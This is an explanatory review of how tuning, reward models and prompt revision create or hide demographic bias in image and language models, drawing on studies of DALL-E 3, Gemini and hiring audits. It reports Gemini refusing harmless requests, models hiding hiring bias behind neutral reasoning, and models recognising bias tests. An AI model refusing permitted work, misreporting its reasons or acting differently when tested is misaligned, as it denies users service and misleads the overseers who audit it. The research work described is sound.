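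Narrowing favours the group with the single most likely example, which is not always the larger group. If a model writes about women half the time and calls all of them Sarah, but spreads the men evenly over ten names, Sarah has a probability of 50% and each man's name has 5%. Squaring these gives 0.25 for Sarah and 0.0025 for each man's name, so women would make up 91% of the characters. This might be one reason why different models have opposite gender defaults.

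Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning makes models' answers less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found that variety survived when a model learned to imitate example answers but fell when it learned from preferences. After the preference stage, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a standard test, the models' repeated answers all had the same meaning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites another study that found a large loss of variety at the imitation stage.

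*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough by itself to make a model's output less varied. A model that always writes the same good story can get the same average reward as one that alternates between ten equally good stories, so maximising reward does not preserve variety. On this view, unbiased annotators would not solve the problem. But this loss of variety isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that some models' output was more varied than the human text it should match.

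The examples used in tuning can also introduce a default directly. Some language models keep writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The web text a model learns from first is vastly larger, but an audit of that text alone could miss the source of a character's name and of the gender and ethnicity it implies.

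### What image ratings reward

People's preferences between pictures depend partly on the faces in them. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, including when they were told to judge only image quality.

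Reward models learn the same preference. The team edited 40 facial features one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest link with the score in four of the five reward models tested. When they tuned two image generators with such scores, the faces became more attractive, noticeably younger and noticeably more female. This could help explain why Gemini mostly draws young women, but no direct evidence connects the two.

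Optimizing for a reward can even override the request. Mannering and colleagues asked the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the random starting noise to raise the reward. The predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same method to study race. They searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, say, an Asian woman for the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise the image's score from a reward model, without changing the prompt. With HPS, 89% of the people who did not look white at first looked white afterwards, compared with 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP used as a reward model. People who looked white at first nearly always still did.

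The control makes this more convincing. When the team lowered the score instead of raising it, Asian, Black and Latino people kept their appearance more often. If the adjustments had damaged the pictures in a way that made everyone look white, lowering the score should have had the same effect as raising it.

This experiment changed the noise for individual pictures, not the generator. It shows the direction in which the scores shift the pictures, but it can't show how much a company's tuning has changed a finished product. The team also used CLIP to decide who looked white, so CLIP's errors may affect the exact percentages.

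The effect on gender is less consistent. ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women into men, whereas in Mannering and colleagues' experiment, tuning made the faces more female. The two teams used different prompts. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward models tend to score men higher in mostly male jobs and women higher in mostly female ones. A preference for attractive faces may favour women in portraits, while a preference for familiar images favours men in pictures of many jobs.

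### Training on generated pictures

Generated pictures already influence later models. Most of the reward models that Mannering and colleagues studied learned only from people's rankings of AI-generated images. Developers use such models to tune new generators and select training images. If the generated pictures include few Black people, the rankings provide little evidence about which pictures of Black people users like.

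Abdel Magid and colleagues warn that these biases could compound exponentially as more systems use synthetic images. This is a forecast, because their experiment shows a strong pull within a single round of optimisation but does not follow a series of models that each learn from the last.

When models are trained on pictures made by earlier models, whether a skew compounds depends on how much real material enters each round. Suppose the first dataset is 55% male and each model raises the odds of a man in its training data to the power 1.5, so that the first model draws 57.5% men. If every later model learned only from the previous one's pictures, the share of men would reach 82% after five rounds and more than 99.9% after ten. If half of each new dataset came from the original pictures, the share of men would settle at about 64%.

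## Corrections made after training and what they leave

A developer who finds a skew in a trained model can try to correct it without retraining it from scratch. Further tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so it can affect every later answer. A system prompt adds hidden text before the user's message and leaves the weights unchanged. Prompt revision changes the user's request before it reaches the image generator. Developers can also block some requests, which changes who appears in the remaining pictures.

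Outsiders often can't tell which of these produced a result. In Social Science Space's *Mahzarin Banaji on Social Cognition* (2026), the Harvard psychologist describes a test in which the website version of ChatGPT matched its own name with good words and a rival's name with bad ones. The same model showed no such preference when Banaji's team used it through the interface for programmers. A student found that the website's hidden instructions included a line telling the model that it was ChatGPT. When the team added this line to the other version, the preference appeared there too. Audits of ethnic and gender bias could also produce results that don't hold for the website, which most of the public uses, because researchers usually need the programmers' interface to run a proper experiment.

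Banaji also remembers asking an early version of GPT-3 about its implicit biases and getting the answer "I am a white male". A month later, the same question produced a standard paragraph about biased training data. Banaji concludes that the developers had changed what the model would say but not what it had learned. Two answers are weak evidence for this, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. But Banaji says the team's later experiments also found associations that tuned models do not report when asked.

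### One request through a revision step

The language model that revises prompts for DALL-E 3 turned the request "a family" into a paragraph about five people having a picnic. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* quotes the paragraph, which makes the mother East Asian, the father white, the teenage daughter Black, the younger son South Asian and the toddler Middle Eastern. The image generator therefore didn't have to choose anyone's ethnicity. Someone who counted the people in the picture might credit the generator with the even mixture that the language model had chosen.

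Few real families look like this. The revision put all the variety into one picture, but drawing many families that differ from each other would be more realistic.

When asked for "a couple", Google's Imagen 4 revised the prompt to specify a man and a woman on a beach at sunset. The revised prompt described their hair and clothes but left their ethnicity to the generator.

A small change in a prompt's wording can determine whether DALL-E 3 adds diversity when it revises the prompt. When Baum and Villasenor (2024) entered "a group of rich people" for *Rendering misrepresentation*, the revised prompt they printed as an example began with "A diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety. For "rich people", the revised prompt did not mention diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it.

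For "a successful person", none of the 20 revised prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet all 20 pictures showed someone who looked white, male and young. Those traits must have come from the generator. The sample is small, but if the generator produced such pictures 85% of the time, the chance of getting 20 out of 20 would be only 4%.

A revision step can therefore hide a default without removing it. Suppose a generator draws white people 96% of the time when the text leaves ethnicity open, and a revision step names an ethnicity in 40% of requests, choosing evenly among five groups. The share of white people in the finished pictures is then:

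0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.96 ≈ 0.66

An audit would report 66%, but users whose wording did not trigger the revision would still see white people 96% of the time.

### Testing the revision step separately

For the study that published the picnic example, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work, religion and policing. They then made 31 versions of each, adding a place and translating the prompt into a language used there. With the originals, this gave 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They sent them all to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 and collected the revised text and the pictures.

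The team measured how much naming a place changed the revised prompt by calculating the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the revisions with and without the place. The United States had the smallest distance in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the largest, at up to 0.47. The prompts without a place were in English, so translation may account for part of the gap between Finland and the US.

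The revisions also added the same few ideas to very different requests. Between 77% and 96% of the revised Swiss and Nordic prompts contained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words, such as "snow" or "chalet". Asked for an opposition politician in Australia, DALL-E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to the prompt.

A generator might draw koalas even without the revised text, so none of this proves that the revision changes the pictures. To test that, the team gave the original and revised prompts from GPT Image 1.5 to two generators that have no revision step, Flux 2 and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Each generator's own biases and settings were the same for both prompts, so any consistent difference between the pictures must come from the revision. A vision-language model described every picture, and the team measured how much each description differed from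 that of the matching picture whose prompt named no country.

| Country in the prompt | Flux 2, original | Flux 2, revised | Stable Diffusion XL, original | Stable Diffusion XL, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.529 | 0.627 | 0.601 | 0.647 |
| United Kingdom | 0.588 | 0.698 | 0.647 | 0.708 |
| Australia | 0.583 | 0.660 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| India | 0.692 | 0.743 | 0.775 | 0.780 |

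These are median distances. All the increases are statistically significant except the one for India in Stable Diffusion XL, which already drew markedly Indian scenes from the original prompts.

The distances may overstate how much of the change is cultural. A revision adds arbitrary details, such as a sunset, so two revised prompts could differ more than two short ones even if neither contained a stereotype. In Flux 2, the typical increase was largest for the United States, the country whose pictures gained the least distinctive vocabulary. Comparing two revisions of the same prompt would show how much of the distance comes from arbitrary detail.

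Individual words in the descriptions are better evidence. For pictures of the UK, revision raised the share of descriptions containing "jack", as in Union Jack, from 11.7% to 39.8% in Flux 2 and from 1.8% to 17.9% in Stable Diffusion XL. Deserts appeared in 14.3% of Flux 2's Australian pictures after revision, up from none.

The study also scores how far each country's pictures rely on a narrow set of words, and the UK's score rose by 52% in Flux 2. The score is an average of two fractions, so it cannot exceed 1, but the UK's is published as 1.29. The published values therefore need correcting, although the percentage increase would still be right if the team added the fractions instead of averaging them.

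A skew in a finished picture may therefore come from the language model that rewrites the prompt rather than from the pictures used to train the generator. Training data could still be the source, since the language model may have picked up the same clichés from the text it was trained on.

The experiment covers four English-speaking settings, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland, and measures cultural scenery rather than ethnicity or gender. However, six of the ten most distinctive words in DALL-E 3's revisions for mainland China were names of ethnic groups, including Han, Uighur and Tibetan, while the lists for the other two systems had none. Together with the picnic example, this suggests that DALL-E 3's revision step was particularly likely to assign people an ethnicity.

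### Asking a language model for variety

Developers can use the same mechanism to make pictures less skewed. Peinl had four language models look for likely biases in 41 requests and write four new prompts for each request. Three image generators then drew pictures from these prompts. The table shows how three vision-language models labelled the people that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew for the 14 job prompts.

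| Prompts written by | White | Black | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (unchanged) | 74.6% | 6.8% | 61.0% |
| ChatGPT | 41.4% | 22.4% | 53.4% |
| Claude | 35.3% | 25.0% | 55.9% |
| Llama | 50.8% | 19.7% | 54.1% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 26.3% | 50.9% |

With about 60 people per row, each figure has a sampling error of up to 13 percentage points either way. Chance could explain the fall in the share of men, but not the fall in the share of white people.

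The results for individual jobs give better evidence about gender. With the unchanged prompts, eight jobs had no women and four had no men. The overall figure of 61% did not show this because the two kinds of job partly cancelled each other out. After Claude rewrote the prompts, every job included the gender that had been rare or missing. When ChatGPT rewrote them, one job still lacked that gender, compared with two for Mistral and seven for Llama.

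A language model can only correct a bias that it predicts. None of the four language models predicted that images of "an emotional person" would usually show a woman, so they mostly varied age, ethnicity and emotion instead of gender. For "thug", Mistral replaced Stable Diffusion XL's four Black men with four white men, which reversed the stereotype without adding variety. ChatGPT varied the type of person, with a woman in gang-style clothes, a biker, a masked graffiti artist and a hooded man in an alley.

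Variety is easier to add to four pictures than to one. Peinl found that a smaller model, Phi-4, kept producing requests for "diverse representation", which makes no sense for a picture of one person. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* reports that group pictures of anaesthetists and other hospital specialists were somewhat less skewed than individual ones, but light-skinned young men still dominated.

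One solution for single pictures would be to have ordinary software pick a group at random, with fixed probabilities, before the language model writes the prompt. The developer would have to set those probabilities, and so choose a baseline openly.

### Overcorrection

A developer overcorrects by pushing an output past the chosen baseline, or by applying a correction to requests where it doesn't belong. Whether a correction has gone too far can depend on the baseline. For example, men made up a larger share of DALL-E 3's nurses than of US nurses, but still less than half. If a correction caused this, it went too far relative to the US workforce but not far enough to reach an even split.

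The best-known case is from early 2024, when Google's Gemini app drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that Google paused the feature in February after a surge of complaints, including from Elon Musk, that the company was "woke". Baum and Villasenor mention that Meta's image generator similarly drew racially diverse Founding Fathers of the United States.

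In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explains that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want just one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan says Google did not want it to refuse pictures of any group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

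The same correction was reasonable for the dog walker and wrong for the soldiers. An audit that used only neutral prompts would probably have given Gemini a good score for variety. To avoid the mistake, a system has to detect when a request implies a particular population, even if the user names no ethnicity. That is easy for a German soldier in 1943 but harder for a sailor in Nelson's navy or a cowboy in 1880, because those groups were more ethnically mixed than many people imagine and a picture of a Black man could be accurate.

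Peinl tested similar requests and found that the language models handled most of them correctly. However, Mistral made three of four kings of England female and requested a person of colour, and ChatGPT requested a female pope, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew as a Black pope. The language models did worse with long, detailed prompts, where they changed things the user had deliberately specified. For example, Mistral turned a soldier into four women.

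Raghavan didn't explain in his post whether the tuning changed the model's weights, its hidden instructions or the users' prompts, so we can't tell from this episode which kind of correction is most likely to overshoot. The tuning also didn't lead to lasting variety, since a later Gemini image model drew mostly white people for neutral prompts in Balestri's audit.

### Did OpenAI steer DALL-E 3 away from Black criminals?

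Cordero and colleagues raised this possibility because DALL-E 3 drew most criminals as white and few as Black. They inferred it from the pictures and did not observe an instruction, a revised prompt or a change to the model.

The suggestion is plausible, since the picnic example shows that DALL-E 3's revision step could assign ethnicities. But the pictures of "a successful person" show that DALL-E 3 could also draw only white men when the revised text did not specify ethnicity, so a white majority can occur without steering.

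Another explanation is that the revision step added varied ethnicities to ordinary requests but not to unflattering ones, so the generator defaulted to white people for "criminal" and "corrupt". Wrongdoers would then be whiter than the people in other pictures, as Cordero and colleagues found, even without a rule about Black people in particular. Nobody has tested this, though it would have been simple to do because OpenAI's programming interface returned DALL-E 3's revised prompts. If the revised prompts for "a criminal" often specified a white man, the revision step was causing the result, whereas prompts that named no ethnicity would mean the cause lay in the generator or its tuning.

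In *AI-Generated Images of Substance Use and Recovery*, Heley, Hom and Laestadius (2026) used ChatGPT to make 42 pictures from prompts about addiction, such as "an addict" and "a person in recovery from addiction". White men were the main figure in 81% of the pictures. The team then uploaded five sets of guidelines on respectful images of drug use and repeated the prompts. In the new pictures, Black women were the main figure in 74%.

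Heley and colleagues cannot tell whether the white men in the original images reflect the training data or tuning to avoid stigmatising minorities. The reversal is easier to trace in one example. When they asked ChatGPT to write a compassionate prompt, it described "an adult individual" without the guidelines and a Black woman in her early thirties with them. So the guidelines changed the group in the text before any picture was made.

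The guidelines made the pictures much less stigmatising. No picture met three or more of the team's six criteria for stigma, compared with 38% before. But the guidelines replaced one narrow default with another, and neither set of pictures included any Asian people.

### What "funnier" pictures reveal

A correction may also protect the groups that developers worry about but not others. Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni tested this with ChatGPT, which used DALL-E to make its pictures. According to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*, two assistants entered 150 prompts about human activities, then asked for a funnier version of each picture. They repeated the process, producing 600 images in total.

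Old people, heavy people and people with poor eyesight became more common in the funnier versions, often as caricatures, while women and racial minorities became less common. Saumure had expected the opposite. He suggests that companies overcorrect for race and gender, where bias attracts the most criticism, and do too little about age, weight and disability.

That explanation fits the results, but there are others. Thick glasses and a large belly are stock devices of cartoons, so a model could add them without any correction for race or gender. The fall in the share of women also started from a very low level, since only 9.8% of the original pictures featured women. That is not what we would expect from a system that had overcorrected for gender. (PsyPost gives the national averages as 73.6% for women and 50.5% for high body weight, which are almost certainly the wrong way round.)

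The team also compared ChatGPT's written descriptions with the pictures and found that most of the change seemed to come from DALL-E. A developer who corrected only the text would have missed most of the change. Correcting one bias can also worsen another. Hamidieh and colleagues found that reducing gender bias in CLIP increased its racial bias.

Language models show related patterns when they write or judge jokes. Dogra (2026) found that stereotypical or toxic jokes received humour scores 10% to 21% higher on average. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), models refused jokes from speakers in privileged groups up to 67.5% more often than jokes from other speakers. That could be overcorrection, but some difference may be reasonable, because a joke about a minority can mean something different when a member of the majority tells it.

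### Judging character from faces

Tuning has also failed to stop models from judging people by their facial features. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, ran 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. Most used computer-generated faces that other researchers had altered in small steps to look more or less competent or trustworthy. A model saw two versions of a face and had to choose one. The "expected" choice is the one that people's ratings would predict, although such ratings have little or no basis in a person's real character.

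GPT-4o chose the expected face as more competent in 87.8% of trials and as more trustworthy in 72.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The team then asked it which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face in 68.7% of trials, rising to 91.1% for the most different pairs and falling to 52.8%, no better than chance, for the most similar ones. The paper combines the three crimes, so it gives no separate figure for serial killers. The team had also dropped questions that GPT-4o refused to answer in a pilot, so the result doesn't show how often it would refuse such requests.

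The three newer models answered only the questions about competence and about three decisions based on it, such as whom to hire as university president.

| Model | Expected face chosen as more competent | Expected face chosen in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

All three newer models relied on faces more than GPT-4o did when making decisions. Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the expected face as more competent about 63% of the time, and suggest that the models amplify the human bias. However, people disagree about faces, while one model tends to give the same answer repeatedly, so a higher percentage could reflect consistency as well as a stronger bias. The models were also probably more willing to choose because the researchers told them to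 rely on their instincts when unsure.

The models may have learned these judgments from people's descriptions of each other. Wolfe and colleagues found that humanlike impressions of trustworthiness appeared only in the CLIP models with the largest training set. Lehr and colleagues argue that developers have since corrected well-known biases, such as those about race and gender, without teaching models to avoid unfair judgments in general. Their experiments support the claim about faces, but they did not test race or gender the same way, so the contrast between face judgments and these corrected biases relies on other studies.

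The study therefore gives no direct evidence of which ethnicity or gender a model associates with serial killers. It does suggest how gender bias could arise indirectly, because people also see the more competent-looking faces as more masculine. A model that tends to choose those faces for a job could favour masculine-looking people even if nobody mentions gender. To test this, researchers would need faces that differ in masculinity but look equally competent. To test for racial bias, they would need faces of different ethnicities that people rate as equally competent and trustworthy.

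## From association to unequal treatment

An image generator that rarely draws Black people causes a representational harm, which is a demeaning or missing portrayal. It does not deny anyone a job, which would be an allocative harm, meaning an unfair share of jobs, credit or liberty. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) draws on a 2020 review that gives denigration as an example of representational harm and the distribution of jobs as an example of allocative harm.

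Discrimination, or unequal treatment, means that someone gets a worse result than an otherwise identical person from another group would. The usual test is to change only the name or pronoun in an application and see whether the decision changes.

A skewed picture doesn't establish discrimination in this sense. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99% of its pictures of "a human being", which may be a representational harm, but the experiment included no woman whom the model treated worse than a man. Skewed totals aren't enough either. If software shortlists 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the cause could be bias or a difference in their applications. (The law in many countries also covers rules that disadvantage a group without mentioning it, which is a broader idea.)

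An association leads to discrimination only if the model holds it, it is active in a real task, it changes a decision, and that decision affects someone. A model might link women with warmth but not use this link when it checks a tax return. It might also make a biased decision that nobody acts on.

### Word associations and choices between two people

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Developers had already tuned all eight to avoid prejudice, and GPT-4 had looked fair on standard tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" 98% of the time.

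Their word association test gives a model a shuffled list of words and tells it to write one of two names or group labels after each. For the names Julia and Ben, with words about weddings and offices, the score is:

bias = share of Julia's words that are about weddings + share of Ben's words that are about offices − 1

If Julia gets five wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every word followed the stereotype.

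The models showed a significant bias on 19 of the 21 topics, though on sexual orientation the bias favoured gay people. The bias was strongest for race, especially when the models linked the word "black" with guilt, weapons and unpleasant things. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The models showed no such bias with Asian and Hispanic names.

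The team also wrote decisions between two people to test each stereotype. In one, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Other decisions had lower stakes, such as which of two preschoolers should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The models refused about 20% of these requests, most often those about guilt and weapons.

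Dividing the published t-values by the square root of the number of answers gives effect sizes. The average association was 0.42 standard deviations from zero (76.39 / √33,600), and the average decision was 0.22 standard deviations from an even split (36.25 / √26,529). Roughly 61% of the decisions therefore went against the marginalised group, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks together to test whether association predicts choice. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by 2.68. If the chance of such a choice were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1.

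That relationship may be stronger than it would be in practice. GPT-4 did both tasks in response to a single prompt, so it may have kept its choice consistent with the word list it had already written. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word test, which may limit how well the results apply to real decisions. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time. It answered yes about 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science.

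The team calls these biases implicit, by analogy with tests that time people's reactions. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) suggests that "indirect" may be a better word, because the test relies on stated answers and does not measure whether the association is automatic.

Later models still show these associations, but some show them much less when they reason in writing before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test for 15 of the stereotypes. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Across all the models, the link between race and guilt weakened the most.

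Reasoning did not weaken associations with words unrelated to social groups, so Claude may have recognised a stereotype and answered more carefully without losing the association.

### When the model has better evidence

A model that has no other information about two people has little except their group to base a decision on. Real decisions usually involve more information, which could make the association irrelevant.

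*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames that suggest an elite or an ordinary background. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, first estimated how likely people with each surname were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. They then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each application contained four pieces of relevant evidence, and only the name changed.

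On a 100-point scale for high status, Gemini rated elite surnames 62 points above common ones, the largest difference of any model, but the surname had almost no effect on its decisions. For five of the eight models, the surname's effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The strength of a model's association was not significantly correlated with the size of the effect on its decisions (correlation = 0.20, p = 0.63).

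With only eight models, that correlation is very imprecise. The near-zero effects within individual models are stronger evidence, showing that a model can have a strong association that barely affects its behavior. The surnames indicated social class, so the result may not hold for ethnicity or gender.

### Decisions by imaginary people

Language models can also play characters who make decisions. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had six models write personas defined by a gender, a race or a political ideology, with 100 personas per group. Each persona then faced one of four decisions, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood or join a protest against official advice. The team measured the gap between the groups that made a given choice most and least often.

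GPT-4o's personas differed significantly by group in 11 of the 12 combinations of trait and choice, with an average gap of 55 percentage points. In the protest scenario, 99 of 100 Asian personas stayed away, while every Black and Native American persona joined. When the team instead described someone's choice and asked GPT-4o which group that person probably belonged to, the average gap was only 8 points.

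This contrast arises partly because the direct question let GPT-4o reply "unknown", while a persona had to do one thing or the other. When GPT-4o wrote a persona, it also had to say how likely that person would be to, for example, evacuate in an emergency. Without this instruction, its personas showed no significant gap by race or gender in the flood scenario. The stereotype therefore seems to enter mainly when the model writes the persona, before the persona makes any decision.

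The model also exaggerated whichever trait the prompt named. On average, 73% of personas defined by gender evacuated, compared with 39% of those defined by politics, even though everyone has a gender and some political outlook.

These personas are fictional, so the experiment shows stereotyped portrayal rather than discrimination. Such portrayals could lead to allocative harm if officials used the simulations to plan evacuations. GPT-4o got the direction of the difference right in all six cases where Li and colleagues found clear evidence about real people, but they could not check the size of the difference.

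### Hiring

Hiring experiments test unequal treatment most directly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The models decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes for only the white applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. The difference is 510 of 24,024 pairs, an advantage of 2.12 percentage points for white applicants. A field experiment with large US employers had found an advantage of 1.6 points.

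None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black applicants. The table shows five models for which the team reports both a race gap and a gender gap. A positive number means an advantage for white people or for men.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
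| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The largest advantage for Black applicants was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest for women was 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the bias and then reduced it. The results for the OpenAI models fit this explanation, but the experiment did not compare models before and after post-training. The claim about older models is also based only on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

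Other experiments also find a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Rozado in which nearly all of the 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on average across its models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. The helpfulness ratings, in which men and white people scored lowest, are consistent with this preference.

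These preferences are discrimination in the same sense as the older bias against women and Black people. They also show that unequal treatment does not have to come from an unfavourable stereotype of the group treated worse. For instance, if developers overcorrected for bias, a model could favour women without associating men with anything bad.

The preferences can grow when the task becomes more realistic. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias in simple hiring tests that told models not to discriminate. Adding details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, led to differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Any bias favoured Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations that did not reveal the bias.

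Karvonen and Marks then changed the internal activity of the open models. They averaged a model's activity for texts about each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents race or gender. While the model read an application, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. With this change, the bias usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%.

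This is the best evidence that a model's information about a person's group affects its hiring decisions. It doesn't show which association matters, because the change removes information about race or gender in general rather than one stereotype.

#### Newer models and disguised tests

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found much less bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers sent the models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications from AgentFairBench. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four.

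In the open version of the ranking test, the four applications differed only in their names, and the models ranked all four equally every time. They also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show whether the models were hiding a preference. When asked what such requests were for, the models called them tests of bias 89% of the time. In the disguised version, the applications also varied in quality, with each race equally common at each level. In 2% of those cases, the models said without being asked that they were seeing a bias test.

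None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, but this difference was not significant after the correction. In the rankings, being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of race.

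To check their method, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial differences in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish the smallest differences from zero. Their prompts were also short and lacked the company details that brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. The newest models may be fairer, but it would be useful to test them with realistic prompts.

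Order mattered even more in some older models. According to *Fragile preferences*, when GPT-4o mini compared a man and a woman, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. This bias is unfair to individuals, but it cancels out between groups if the order is random. It may not cancel out if an employer lists candidates alphabetically, since surnames differ between ethnic groups.

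#### Results that still disadvantage women

A model can favour women on average and still disadvantage them in some jobs. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared job adverts that used "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, with adverts that used "communal" language, which stresses cooperation. Six open-weight models gave female candidates an average of 7.53 out of 10 for the communal adverts and 6.72 for the agentic ones. Men's scores did not change significantly. An employer's choice of words could therefore reduce women's chances of an interview, even if the same wording applied to every candidate.

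Whether a model favors women can also depend on how the decision is set up. Suppose a model scores a woman 8.0 as a secretary and 7.2 as an executive, and a man 7.0 for both (these scores are invented). If it fills one job at a time, it will prefer the woman for either. But if it must give each person a different job, it gets the highest total score by making her the secretary and him the executive (15.0 against 14.2). The models in Bai and colleagues' study made this second kind of decision, so those results and the preference for women in hiring could both be right.

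### Do bias tests predict ordinary use?

Developers often choose short tests because they are easy to run, but a good score may be a poor predictor of results on longer tasks. Lum and colleagues compared three short tests with the same measures applied to bedtime stories, user profiles and English-learning exercises. In one short test, the model has to say whom "she" refers to in "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients". In the longer tasks, the model wrote about someone in one of 40 occupations, and the team counted the pronouns.

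The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was the least biased of three sizes on all three short measures. On the longer tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and task, while a size picked at random would be the least biased in about three. Results for Google's Flan-PaLM models were similar. Results also differed between the longer tasks, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write skewed user profiles.

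The study tested only seven models from two families, all now old, so it can't show that short tests are always useless, but later work raises similar doubts. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used tests rank the same models differently. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that adding irrelevant context changes models' answers, and concludes that tests without context can underestimate bias as well as overestimate it.

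In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used real requests to test whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names, which it can store from earlier chats. They took the first message of a chat and generated answers for users with different names. A language model then judged whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by recommending nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Because answers also vary at random, the team subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the rate of pairs that reinforced it.

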